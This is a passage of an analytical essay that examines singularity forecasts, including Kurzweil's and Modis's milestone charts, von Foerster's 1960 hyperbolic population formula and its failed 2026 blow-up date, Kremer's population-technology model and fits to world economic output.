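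His mathematical point is right, as A ln A shows, and Ord's analysis of generation times strengthens it. The doubling time of the sequence 2, 6, 42, 1,806 shrinks towards zero, but there is no singularity because each round takes as long as the last. His claim about the natural and human world is weaker. The AI researcher Paul Christiano commented on the post that human population growth had risen over history from about 0.001% a year to 1%, and that most measures of human output had also grown faster than exponentially over the long run. He agreed that growth rates cannot rise forever, but thought the useful question was whether economic growth could still reach 10% or 100% a year, which most people would count as a singularity even though nothing would be infinite.

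Felten's objection also leaves open how to treat a model that fits the data well but predicts a blow-up. Sandberg compares such models to Newton's and Einstein's equations of gravity, which also contain singularities. Physicists take these as signs of where the theory stops applying, but still use it elsewhere. He thinks people should judge a growth model by how well it fits the past and present, and treat its blow-up as a likely sign that some factor the model leaves out will become important near that date. Ord takes the same view, and Solomonoff had already written that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations are breaking down.

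On this reading, growth must depart from the model before the blow-up date T, however well the model fits, but the model does not show how. Growth might slow down, a crisis might interrupt it, or it might shift to a steep but finite exponential. The change may also come long before T. For example, the hyperbola that researchers fitted to world population stopped matching the data after about 1970.

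Sandberg describes a model of city growth by the physicist Geoffrey West and colleagues that explicitly uses a singularity to predict a series of crises. Larger cities produce more wealth and innovation per person, so the growth equation has an exponent above 1 and reaches infinity at a finite date. The modellers expect resources to run short before that date, after which the city shrinks unless a major innovation raises the limits and starts a new cycle. Each cycle begins with a larger city and is therefore shorter, so the innovations have to arrive faster and faster.

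Treating a blow-up as a deadline also requires checking that it isn't just a product of the units, because changing the scale can turn one kind of growth into another. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, but these ratings are logarithms of a player's strength, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown roughly exponentially. Ord shows that this particular change of scale doesn't remove a blow-up, because if a quantity becomes infinite, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date.

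A singularity can disappear when the measure changes. Suppose engineers measure a machine by the average time it runs between failures. If the machine becomes perfectly reliable, that time becomes infinite, while the share of tasks it completes correctly rises only from, say, 99% to 100%. The same ordinary improvement produces a singularity on the first measure but not on the second. Ord gives a similar warning about the time horizon, which measures AI capability by how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate. An infinite time horizon would mean that the system could do tasks of the tested kind at any length without error. It might still lack abilities that those tasks don't require, such as learning continually or learning from few examples.

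## Lists of milestones in evolution and technology

The claim that technology continues human evolution at an ever faster pace rests largely on lists of important events, from the first cells to the World Wide Web. These lists concern the singularity in the sense of accelerating change. If the events get closer together as they approach a particular date, that date might be a threshold, but the way people choose the events could also produce this pattern.

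### How Kurzweil's chart works

In the chapter of his 2005 book that The Kurzweil Library hosts, Kurzweil plots about twenty events on a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event on the list. Both axes are logarithmic. The chart runs from the origin of life, two billion years before the next event, to the personal computer, 14 years before the World Wide Web. The points in between lie close to a straight line.

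The line falls at roughly 45 degrees, so the gap after an event is roughly proportional to the event's age. Kurzweil writes that order and complexity grow exponentially in these charts, but the line implies faster growth. If the rate of events doubled every ten years, events from one year ago and three years ago would have similar gaps, and the line would level off near the present. A line that keeps falling at 45 degrees implies that the rate of events grows hyperbolically, becoming infinite at the present.

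Kurzweil argues that the line does not depend on which events he picked. To support this, he plots fifteen lists together, including Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", timelines from the American Museum of Natural History and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and a list by the biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. Dates differ between the lists, which thickens the line, but Kurzweil considers the overall trend very clear.

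The lists came from Modis, who had collected 302 dates from thirteen sources in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). He sorted the dates into time bins that lengthen towards the past, each chosen to contain one cluster, and used the peak of each cluster as the date of one "canonical" milestone. The 28 milestones begin with the Big Bang and end with the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dates together to 1995. Kurzweil also plots these milestones and gets the same line with less scatter.

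Modis's bins help produce that result. They are wider further back in time, which makes their widths similar on a logarithmic scale, so picking one milestone from each bin gives a fairly even spacing on that scale.

### What the axes do to any list

The gap after a listed event can't be longer than the event's age, because the next event has already happened, so every point lies on or below the diagonal where gap and age are equal. Every gap is 50% of the age if each event is half as old as the one before, and 90% if each is a tenth as old. On a logarithmic axis those two lines are only a quarter of a power of ten apart, so any list with fairly even logarithmic spacing produces a similar plot.

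A list can have this spacing even if history never speeds up. For example, major events could happen once every hundred years and all be equally important. A historian in the year 2000 can't list them all and knows more about recent times, so she keeps one event each time the distance to the present halves. The table shows her list, and then how the same events would look to someone drawing the chart in 1800.

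| Years before 2000 | Gap to next event | Gap as share of age in 2000 | Years before 1800 | Gap as share of age in 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,800 | 6,400 | 50% | 12,600 | 51% |
| 6,400 | 3,200 | 50% | 6,200 | 52% |
| 3,200 | 1,600 | 50% | 3,000 | 53% |
| 1,600 | 800 | 50% | 1,400 | 57% |
| 800 | 400 | 50% | 600 | 67% |
| 400 | 200 | 50% | 200 | 100% |

Her chart is a perfectly straight line heading for the year 2000. If time is measured back from 1800 instead, the same events still lie near a straight line, but it heads for 1800. The last few points drift up towards the diagonal, but a factor of two is less than a third of a power of ten, and Kurzweil's chart covers about nine powers of ten. A historian living in 1800 who chose events by the same rule would get a perfectly straight line.

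In The Technium, Kelly uses this argument against Kurzweil's chart. The chart stops about thirty years before the present, and when the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line, it indicated that the singularity was already happening. Kelly adds that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the graph in 1800, it would have placed the singularity in 1800.

Modis's milestones support Kelly's argument. From the first cities onward, the gap between each milestone and the next is 41% to 90% of the earlier one's age, measured from 2000. If one removes the milestones after 1800 and measures age from that year, the range is 45% to 93%. In both cases the last gap has the highest percentage.

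Kelly overstates the case when he writes that any graph with two logarithmic axes will show a singularity at time zero. In an imaginary world where one milestone occurs every hundred years, the gaps between events on a complete list would plot as a horizontal line at one hundred years. The line falls toward the present only when older events on the list are further apart, and it is hard to tell whether such events were actually rarer or the compiler listed fewer of them.

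One could test this by fitting the end date instead of assuming it. Fitting a hyperbola to the events before 1800 in the table would give a blow-up in 2000. If the historian of 1800 had drawn up the list, the same procedure would give 1800. A real threshold should keep its date whichever century the list was compiled in, whereas one that comes from the compilers' memory should fall later in later lists.

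Replying to Kelly, Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that one may extend a straight line only when the time axis is linear, and that "the only point of these graphs is that there has been acceleration". He is right about the axis. Each equal step along a logarithmic axis covers a tenth as many years as the step before, so it never reaches the present, let alone a future date. But this also means that the chart titled "Countdown to Singularity" does not support his date of 2045.

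### Who chose the events

Modis (2006), who supplied the fifteen lists whose agreement Kurzweil cites as evidence of acceleration, denies in *The Singularity Myth* that they are independent. He explains that Boyer's list arrived without dates, which he filled in himself, and that another list consisted of his own guesses. The other twelve lists heavily influenced both the dates and the guesses. One source was a biology professor's class assignment on the Internet. The fifteenth list was Modis's own average of thirteen of the others, which Kurzweil counted as a further source.

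The lists are also weakest at the recent end, which matters most for predicting a date. Of the twelve that Modis took from other people, only Sagan's addresses the twentieth century. Modis added his own list partly for this reason, so the points for modern physics, nuclear energy and the Internet come mainly from him. Kurzweil's own chart divides the century differently, with separate entries for the computer and the personal computer. Its last gap is 14 years, compared with 45 years in Modis's 2002 list.

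Sagan's list compresses the history of the universe into one calendar year, in which a second represents about 475 years. Modis noticed that Sagan seemed to be choosing something for each time slot. The dates in Modis's appendix confirm this, since Sagan's eleven entries from 4,800 years ago to the present are all 400 to 500 years apart, or about one calendar second. Sagan's is the only list with its own dates that runs from the Big Bang to the present, and because of its format it shows no acceleration over the last five thousand years.

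Even fifteen independent lists could share a bias, because all the compilers were modern humans, with better records of recent times and more interest in their own ancestors. After the first primates, the biological milestones in Modis's set follow the human line through early apes, the split from chimpanzees and the first stone tools, and leave out other lineages, such as beetles and grasses. This narrow focus helps the list move smoothly from biological evolution to technology.

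Modis (2025) raises the problem of memory himself in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, reprinting a passage from 2012 in which he wondered whether there was any large-scale acceleration at all. An acquaintance had told him to include Facebook, which she thought as important as the Internet, and he asked whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. If events lose importance simply by receding into the past, he wrote, that alone would explain the apparent acceleration. He answers that a handful of supremely important events should survive the passage of time, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period short enough for people to remember well. Relying on recent milestones reduces the problem of forgetting, but it makes the forecasts depend on the period in which it is hardest to tell which events will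 turn out to matter.

Over longer periods, forgetting is a much less plausible explanation. In the 2025 list, the eight milestones from classical Greece and the Buddha to AI are about 370 years apart on average, while the control of fire and the emergence of *Homo sapiens* are 400,000 years apart. If the pace had been constant, that earlier gap would have to contain more than a thousand lost changes, each comparable to printing or the steam engine, among people whose surviving stone tools changed very slowly. The lists therefore support acceleration between the Stone Age and the modern world. They are much less informative about whether it continued from 1900 to 2000, because adding or dropping a single event changes the answer for that period.

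It is also unclear whether one law covers the whole period. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, treats the first few billion years of the universe as a separate pattern, in which development slowed. Modis found that leaving out the milestones before humans hardly changes his fitted curves, because the earlier points all follow the same simple trend. The biological milestones therefore barely affect where he places the turning point.

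### Modis's peak

Modis used the milestones to argue that change is about to slow down. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumes that all milestones are equally important. The complexity each one adds is therefore inversely proportional to the gap after it. This makes "complexity" another name for the rate of events, which leads to odd results. For example, Modis had forecast the milestone after the Internet for 2033. He later decided that this milestone was AI and that it had arrived in 2023, which cut the gap from 38 years to 28 and raised the Internet's calculated complexity by more than a third.

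In 2002 Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic pattern to these values, using each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date. In his exponential fit, each gap is about 47% of the one before, so the gaps after the Internet are 13.4, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 years and so on. They add up to about 25 years, so infinitely many milestones would have arrived by about 2020. An exponential in milestone number is a hyperbola in time, and the shrinking gaps satisfy Ord's Zeno condition. In 2012 Modis pointed out that the exponential pattern would produce more milestones during 2025 than during the whole twentieth century.

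Modis preferred the logistic pattern, in which the rate of change peaked around 1990 and the next milestones would arrive in about 2033 and 2078. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* also notes that his sequence could be the first half of a logistic curve or could culminate in a singularity. Modis gave the logistic a confidence level of 70% and the exponential 30%, but wrote in 2006 that there were "too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously".

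The exponential fit predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, but *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) reported that none had appeared. If AI in 2023 is the next milestone, the gap of 28 years is closer to the logistic forecast of 38 than to the exponential forecast of 13. This is evidence against the exponential fit, but Modis also decided which events counted as milestones. Someone who considered the smartphone or gene editing as important as the transistor would get a different result.

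For the 2025 paper, Modis restricted the data to human history and compiled a new set of 128 dates. He drew them from the lists by Sagan and Boyer, one by himself and a colleague, 25 events that ChatGPT supplied and he edited, and a few suggestions from other scientists. The dates yield 14 milestones, from the control of fire to AI. The logistic pattern again fits well, with an R² of about 0.98, where 1 would mean the curve accounts for all the variation. It puts the peak at about the present and the next milestone around 2050. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) repeats this forecast but describes the milestone method as a heuristic indicator, not a precise measure.

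The data do not yet contain a decline. In the 2026 list, the gaps from the Renaissance onward are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so the most recent gap is the shortest. The gaps have been shrinking more slowly, as one would expect near a peak, but the downward half of the curve comes entirely from Modis's choice of a function that has to come down. He argues for that choice by analogy with physical systems such as cream stirred into coffee, which forms its most complicated patterns halfway through the mixing. But the analogy doesn't show how far human society has progressed through a similar process.

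The date of the peak also varies with the list. At a reviewer's suggestion, Modis analyzed a separate list of 13 evolutionary transitions by Richard Coren and found a logistic midpoint around 1860. He called this exceptionally good agreement with 1990, given how few events Coren used, but conceded that such agreement must be fortuitous. A difference of 130 years is far too large for deciding whether change is speeding up or slowing down today, though it may be small beside the age of the universe.

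### Hyperbolas and their dates

The Russian researchers Alexander Panov and Andrey Korotayev kept the accelerating pattern and looked for its blow-up date. Panov's list of twenty transitions runs from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, review this work and quote two hyperbolas, in which t is the calendar year and the rate is the number of milestones per year:

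- Modis's milestones: 2.054/(2029 − t)
- Panov's transitions: 1.886/(2027 − t)

The two dates, 2029 from Modis's list and 2027 from Panov's, are only two years apart. By these formulas, the gap to the next event is 49% of the time left until the final date on Modis's list and 53% on Panov's, close to the 50% given by the imaginary historian's rule of one event per halving. A close fit therefore can't show whether the hyperbola describes history or the way people remember it. The older events don't help to fix the date either, because a 1% error in the age of a million-year-old event is ten thousand years.

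Bellina and colleagues propose a mechanism that would produce such a hyperbola. They assume that new things arise as combinations of existing ones, and that larger combinations are less likely to succeed. If the chance that a combination of i elements succeeds is proportional to α^i, with α between 0 and 1, then summing over all combinations of M elements gives an innovation rate that grows as (1 + α)^M. Each milestone multiplies the rate by 1 + α, and the rate becomes infinite at a finite date. They estimate this factor at 1.67 for Modis's list and 1.84 for Panov's. But they chose this rule because they knew of no specific mechanism behind the milestones, and a historian who keeps one event per halving produces the same equation with a factor of 2.

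Their own fits to the two lists give very different dates from the earlier ones:

| List | Earlier fit | Bellina and colleagues' fit |
|---|---|---|
| Modis's milestones | 2029 | 2058 ± 17.8 years |
| Panov's transitions | 2027 | 2016 ± 2.9 years |

The two lists now give singularity dates 42 years apart, and one of those dates had passed before the paper appeared. Bellina and colleagues say the differences from earlier work are probably due to the fitting technique, and conclude that the date depends strongly on where the data end. For Panov's list, changing the technique moves the date by 11 years, nearly four times the stated error.

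Part of the disagreement comes from a dating error. Modis's ages count back from 2000, but Bellina and colleagues count the same numbers back from 2020, which puts the Internet in 2015 instead of 1995. With the original dates, their method gives a singularity in about 2038 instead of 2058. The method also starts from a single recent gap, the 45 years between Modis's milestones for nuclear energy and DNA and for the Internet. If the rest of the fit stays the same, each year added to that gap moves the singularity almost two years later. Dating the Internet to 1985, when it was still a network for researchers, would move the singularity about two decades earlier.

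The singularity disappears when Bellina and colleagues run their model in separate steps, as it does in Ord's analysis of growth in rounds. The next two milestones then fall in 2045 and 2065, the second after the supposed singularity.

They warn that precise dates can look accurate by coincidence. One earlier model of GDP per person predicted a singularity in 2005, close to the 2008 financial crisis, although the model did not include banks. Their own forecast is another example. Once the 20-year error is corrected, the next two milestones fall in 2025, two years from Modis's date for AI, and 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

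They also repeat an older observation about world population, which people can count without deciding which events matter. If Charlemagne had fitted a hyperbola to population data up to the year 800, he would have put the singularity 300 years ahead. Napoleon, with a thousand more years of data, would have put it 30 years ahead.

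## World population and the forecast for 2026

In *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population estimates. The curve became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. The forecast was of a singularity in the mathematical sense.

### The formula of 1960

Demographers often described populations with a logistic curve, in which growth slows as crowding gets worse. That works for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot argued that people are different because they communicate, which lets them form coalitions and act almost like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may play better, so a larger population might grow at a higher percentage rate.

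They assumed that the growth rate rises with a power of the population N:

dN/dt = a0 × N^(1 + 1/k), which gives N = K/(T − t)^k.

The exponent is above 1, so N becomes infinite at the date T. To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. The best fit was:

- T = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11
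- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

Since the exponent k is almost 1, the formula gives world population as roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left until the forecast date in 2026. The population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke and points to the error of five and a half years either way. The fit only placed the blow-up between mid-2021 and mid-2032.

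Other parts of the paper were also playful. The authors ran the formula backwards and dated the first human to 200 billion years ago, about eight times the age astronomers then gave the universe. But they had a serious purpose, and their subtitle made the forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia. They expected technology to keep feeding everyone, so future generations would not starve but "be squeezed to death". To prevent this, they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold population steady. In 1960 that meant halving the birth rate, to an average family of just over two children.

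The computer scientist Luis Rocha discussed the paper with von Foerster. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) writes that von Foerster meant the paper as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that a model with fixed rules cannot predict a system that regulates itself. Rocha says it was also a call to act before the planet's limits regulated the population.

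The historian Alan MacEachern, who has worked in von Foerster's archive, writes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026) that the paper caused something of a sensation and that newspapers and magazines around the world discussed it. Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End On* recounts a 1961 letter to *Science* in which Ansley Coale wrote that most demographers took the whole paper for a joke. The authors replied that Coale should ask a physicist for help with the equations.

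One of their serious arguments was misleading. They wrote that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last data point, which is true in calendar time. But by their formula, world population doubled almost five times between the year 1 and 1958. It would double another five times between 1958 and the start of 2025, and infinitely often in the next 22 months.

### When population left the curve

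The table compares the formula's value at the start of each year with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Actual population compared with formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% higher |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 13% higher |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% higher |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 10% lower |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 91% lower |

The forecast looked accurate for more than thirty years. In the 1970s and 1980s it beat most demographers' projections, according to bdnews24's *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026), which relays a report in The Independent. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (2010), the mathematician Brad Willms notes that population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted date, but finds that the data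 since 1960 no longer support the model. The forecast curve overtook the actual population in the mid-1990s.

Growth had fallen below the formula's rate earlier. During the 1960s world population grew by about 2.0% a year, while the formula implied only 1.6%. In the 1970s both figures were about 1.9%. In the 1980s actual growth slipped to 1.8%, while the formula required 2.4%. The total stayed close to the curve for another decade because it had started out above the curve, so the forecast still looked accurate some fifteen years after the growth law behind it had failed.

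The gap then widened quickly. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, under the formula, population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The actual population in the autumn of 2026 was about 8.3 billion (a UN figure cited by DeGeurin (2026) in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*), and it was growing by less than 1% a year. Even with the blow-up date moved to mid-2032 to allow for the error margin, the formula gives about 29 billion people at the start of 2026.

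Population data also allow a test that milestone lists fail. If k is exactly 1, any two population figures determine a blow-up date, so one can check whether that date stays the same as the data get more recent. The economist Michael Kremer compiled a population series for the last million years in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). The next table is based on his figures for every year except 2000 and 2025, for which it uses UN estimates.

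| Population figures used | Blow-up date they imply |
|---|---|
| 1 and 800 | about 3517 |
| 1000 and 1500 | 2328 |
| 1500 and 1700 | 2159 |
| 1700 and 1800 | 2010 |
| 1800 and 1900 | 2024 |
| 1900 and 1960 | 2030 |
| 1980 and 1990 | 2040 |
| 2000 and 2025 | about 2100 |

Observers in 1800, 1900 and 1960 would each have found a date between 2010 and 2030. Population therefore grew for about 250 years along something close to a hyperbola with a fixed end date. Since about 1980, that date has been moving later by more than one year per year.

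Older population figures do not give a stable date. Bellina and colleagues take their figures of 300 years for Charlemagne and 30 for Napoleon from von Foerster and colleagues, who meant them as margins of error on the date, not as distances into the future. With Kremer's population figures, a forecast made in Napoleon's time would have missed by slightly less than 30 years, but one made in Charlemagne's time would have missed by about 1,500.

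### More people, more ideas

Kremer combined two old ideas to explain why the curve fits for 250 years. Thomas Malthus had argued that the available technology limits population, because people multiply until food is scarce again. Later economists added that a larger population contains more potential inventors, and that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it.

In the simplest version of Kremer's model, output depends on technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land. Because land is fixed, each extra person adds less output than the last, and income per person is A/p^s, where s is land's share of output. Population adjusts until income returns to the subsistence level. If s is about one third, a 1% improvement in technology therefore supports roughly 3% more people.

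Each person also has the same chance of inventing something, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to p. Population growth is 1/s times as fast, which gives

dp/dt = (g/s) × p^2,

where g is research output per person. This is the hyperbolic growth rule. The exponent of 2 follows from the assumptions, and von Foerster's fit to the data had given 2.01.

The model describes the world as a whole because ideas cross borders. Kremer notes that Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but is rich because it can use technology that people elsewhere invented.

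The result also holds under a weaker assumption about research. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, inventors get no help from earlier inventions, and the exponent falls from 2 to about 1.67. That is still above 1, so population still goes to infinity at a finite date. Much of the acceleration comes from the Malthusian half of the loop, in which small gains in technology support large gains in population.

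Kremer tested the model in two ways. First, he compared population growth rates with population levels over a million years. His table puts the population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, growing by 0.0045% a year, and at 3 billion in 1960, growing by 2% a year. The population was about 750 times as large in 1960, and its growth rate about 450 times as high. The relation is loose from one century to the next. Population did not grow in the thirteenth century, when the Mongols invaded much of Eurasia, and it fell in the fourteenth, during the Black Death. Kremer concludes that growth was roughly proportional to population over most of history, but that the simple model does not match recent decades.

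The second test compares societies that had no contact. As the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the larger population of Eurasia and Africa. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* calls this a natural experiment and quotes Kremer's finding that societies with larger initial populations reached higher levels of technology and population density. This is better evidence that population size affects invention than a correlation over time, because two series that both rise will always look related. But there were only a few such regions, and they also differed in climate, crops and domesticable animals.

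In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) compared countries and found support for the Malthusian half of the loop, the theory that better technology before industrialization eventually led to larger populations that were not significantly richer.

The ancient data are the weakest part of the first test. Nobody counted the world's people before modern times, and when totals are low, small errors can greatly change the growth rate. Kremer's series has 5 million people in 5000 BC and 7 million a thousand years later. If the first figure should be 6 million, the growth rate for that millennium falls by more than half. Comparing sources gives only limited reassurance. In a paper on long-run world output hosted by Equitable Growth, the economist Brad DeLong cautions that agreement between historical estimates does not mean they are correct, only that they are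 roughly the same.

How well the 1960 formula fits also depends on which population estimates are used. The formula gives 95 million people in the year 1 and 187 million in the year 1000, but Kremer's series has 170 million and 265 million. The long-run acceleration is beyond serious doubt, since at the growth rate of the 1960s, the 4 million people of 10,000 BC would have become 3 billion in about 330 years. But such data can't establish whether the exponent was 2 or 1.67, or whether one law held for the whole period.

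The Russian researcher Andrey Korotayev and colleagues use a similar pair of equations. In their model, population grows logistically towards a ceiling set by technology, and technology grows in proportion to both itself and population. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen, who reproduces the equations in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, says the model accounts for over 99% of the variation in world population from 500 BC to 1962. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the variation comes from the last two centuries, and any curve that stays low for two thousand years and then shoots up will capture most of it.

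### How falling birth rates broke the loop

The loop depends on prosperity increasing the population. In Kremer's simplest model this happens instantly, so income per person stays constant. He then makes population adjust more slowly, which allows income per person to rise as technology improves. If people above some level of income choose to have fewer children as they get richer, population growth eventually declines. Technology can keep improving, but the gains raise incomes instead of increasing the number of inventors.

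This is broadly what happened. The growth rate of world population peaked in the 1960s, and Shendruk puts today's birth rate at roughly half its 1960 level. Von Foerster and his students had asked for a cut of that size, but it came mostly from individual families' decisions. As Cohen told Gibbs, von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. Total population kept rising because people lived longer and because earlier growth had left many young adults.

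The decline has continued for longer than most forecasters expected. The UN's 2024 fertility report found 131 of 237 countries and areas below 2.1 births per woman, roughly the replacement level, which keeps a population stable without migration. About 68% of the world's people live in those places (Space Daily, *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries having*, 2026). The UN expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that global fertility probably fell below replacement in 2026, and they expect a peak of 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻, *新研究*, 2026).

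*Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2026) attributes the fall in fertility to modern life, which makes childlessness cheap and a third child more expensive. Low- and middle-income countries account for much of the fall. This matters for the loop because slower population growth no longer depends on people first becoming as rich as Europeans or Americans.

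### Refutation or change of regime

The curve's population forecast was wrong by a factor of more than ten. The forecast was explicitly conditional on population continuing to grow as before, which did not happen. The failed condition doesn't make the mathematics wrong, but it also doesn't excuse the forecast, because a forecaster needed to know whether growth would continue as before.

Some physicists think the curve was right about something else. On their reading, a blow-up date marks the time by which one pattern of growth has to give way to another. Sergei Kapitza, who developed a mathematical theory of world population in the 1990s, changed the hyperbola so that it no longer reaches infinity:

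dN/dt = C/((T − t)^2 + τ^2).

Here τ is a little over forty years, which Kapitza related to the length of a human life. Long before T, the τ term makes almost no difference and population follows the old hyperbola, but close to T the term keeps growth finite. The number of people added each year peaks at T, which Kapitza placed around 2000, and the total then levels off at well over 10 billion. In this model, a single curve describes both the long acceleration and the slowdown that ended it.

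Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette also interpreted the blow-up as a transition to a new regime. They combined population with economic and financial data. Heylighen gives their date as 2052, plus or minus ten years.

In its general form, the claim can hardly be wrong, because growth must depart from any hyperbola before the blow-up date, T. If every departure counts as the predicted change of regime, the prediction comes true whether growth slows in 1800, 1965 or 2020, and whether famine, war or contraception slows it. The growth rate of world population began to fall about sixty years before T. Anyone who counts that as a success should set a limit in advance on how early the slowdown can come.

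The reading does contain some information when combined with facts about how fast people reproduce. Even the fastest-growing communities on record, such as the Hutterites of North America, have grown by only about 4% a year through births. Under von Foerster's formula, the whole world would exceed that rate from 2002. A careful reader in 1960 could therefore have correctly predicted that the acceleration would end within about forty years. An exponential curve would not have suggested this. But the prediction gives only a latest date for the end of the acceleration, not what would come next.

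Kapitza's equation is easier to prove wrong, because it also describes population after the regime change. His curve keeps rising towards a ceiling and never falls. If world population peaks and then shrinks, as both the UN and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect, the equation will be wrong, although the regime will still have changed.

### Whether the acceleration moved elsewhere

Heylighen suggests that the feedback between people and technology continued despite the fall in births. Parents with fewer children invest more in each, so people become healthier, better educated and more inventive. Hyperbolic population growth could then have turned into hyperbolic growth in "human potential". He grants that this is difficult to quantify, but he expects technology to grow hyperbolically too, which productivity indices could show.

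This makes the idea testable, and the evidence Kremer discusses is against it. The usual index is total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Kremer cites the economist Charles Jones, who observed that its growth rate had been constant or declining since the Second World War, whereas a hyperbola would require it to rise. Kremer allows that the post-war figures might reflect temporary factors or measurement problems. But a defender of Heylighen's view still has to find a series that kept accelerating after 1960, and give an independent reason for choosing it.

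The essayist Scott Alexander accepts that the acceleration stopped. In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), he argues that economic growth had been speeding up for most of history because wealth supported more people, who had more ideas, which created more wealth. This loop broke around 1960, when richer societies stopped having more children. They could still spend money on training more researchers, but only until they ran out of people to send to university. Alexander suggests that AI might restore the loop, because money could buy more machines that do research.

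For this to work, machines have to replace human researchers and not just assist them, because otherwise the supply of people still limits progress. The outcome also depends on how much earlier ideas help with later ones. Suppose a fixed share of output pays for machine researchers, their price stays the same, and output rises in proportion to technology. If each researcher adds a fixed amount to technology each year, growth is only exponential. Under the same assumption, the old population loop would have produced hyperbolic growth, because a 1% gain in technology supported about 3% more people, while in the new loop it pays for only 1% more machines. The new loop becomes hyperbolic if earlier ideas make researchers more productive, or if machines get cheaper as technology improves. Investors can also buy many machine researchers before the loop exists, so a rapid rise in their number would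 not be enough to show that it does. The growth rate of output would also have to rise, and keep rising after the share of spending on AI had stopped increasing.

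## World economic output

If the acceleration in population moved elsewhere after 1960, total economic output is an obvious place to look, because it rises when people get richer as well as when there are more of them. Economists call it gross world product, the inflation-adjusted market value of everything the world produces in a year. Here "singularity" again means accelerating change. Researchers have looked for two kinds of threshold in the output figures: a date at which a fitted curve becomes infinite, and a jump from one steady growth rate to a much higher one.

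*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, revised 2000) divides history into a few eras of exponential growth, with jumps between them. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) and *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) instead fit single curves that become infinite at a finite time.

| | Hanson | Johansen and Sornette | Roodman |
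|---|---|---|---|
| Output data | 2 million BC to 2000 | Year 0 to 1998, plus population and share prices | 10,000 BC to 2019 |
| Curve | Exponentials that take over from one another | Accelerating growth with ever faster oscillations | Random growth that tends to speed up |
| Date | Next era in about 2067 or 2075 | Blow-up in 2052 | Median blow-up in 2047 |
| Uncertainty | 1963 to 2162, depending on the method | ±10 years | ±16 years |

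Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so all three studies use early figures that are estimates of population multiplied by an income close to subsistence. Roodman's series, for example, starts with 4 million people producing $400 each. A curve that fits ancient output therefore does not independently confirm one that fits ancient population.

### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson used Brad DeLong's series, with newer genetic estimates for the earliest dates, for a total of 54 data points. He first fitted a sum of four exponentials to the data. In such a sum, the slowest exponential dominates at first, and a faster one that started much smaller eventually overtakes it. The fit was good, but it included an era from 1730 to 1903, with a doubling time of 58 years, that he found hard to interpret.

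His preferred model needs only three exponentials. It combines an old mode of growth x with a new one y as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

With a = 1 this is an ordinary sum. A higher a makes the switch sharper, and a lower one makes it more gradual.

| Era | Doubling time | Starts to dominate | a for the switch into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | none |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
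| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |

Farming replaced hunting abruptly, which Hanson thinks makes sense because the two competed for land and labour. The switch to industry is gradual, taking about four centuries. When Hanson wrote, world output was doubling only about every 15 years, and in his model this is because the farming mode still made up half the economy.

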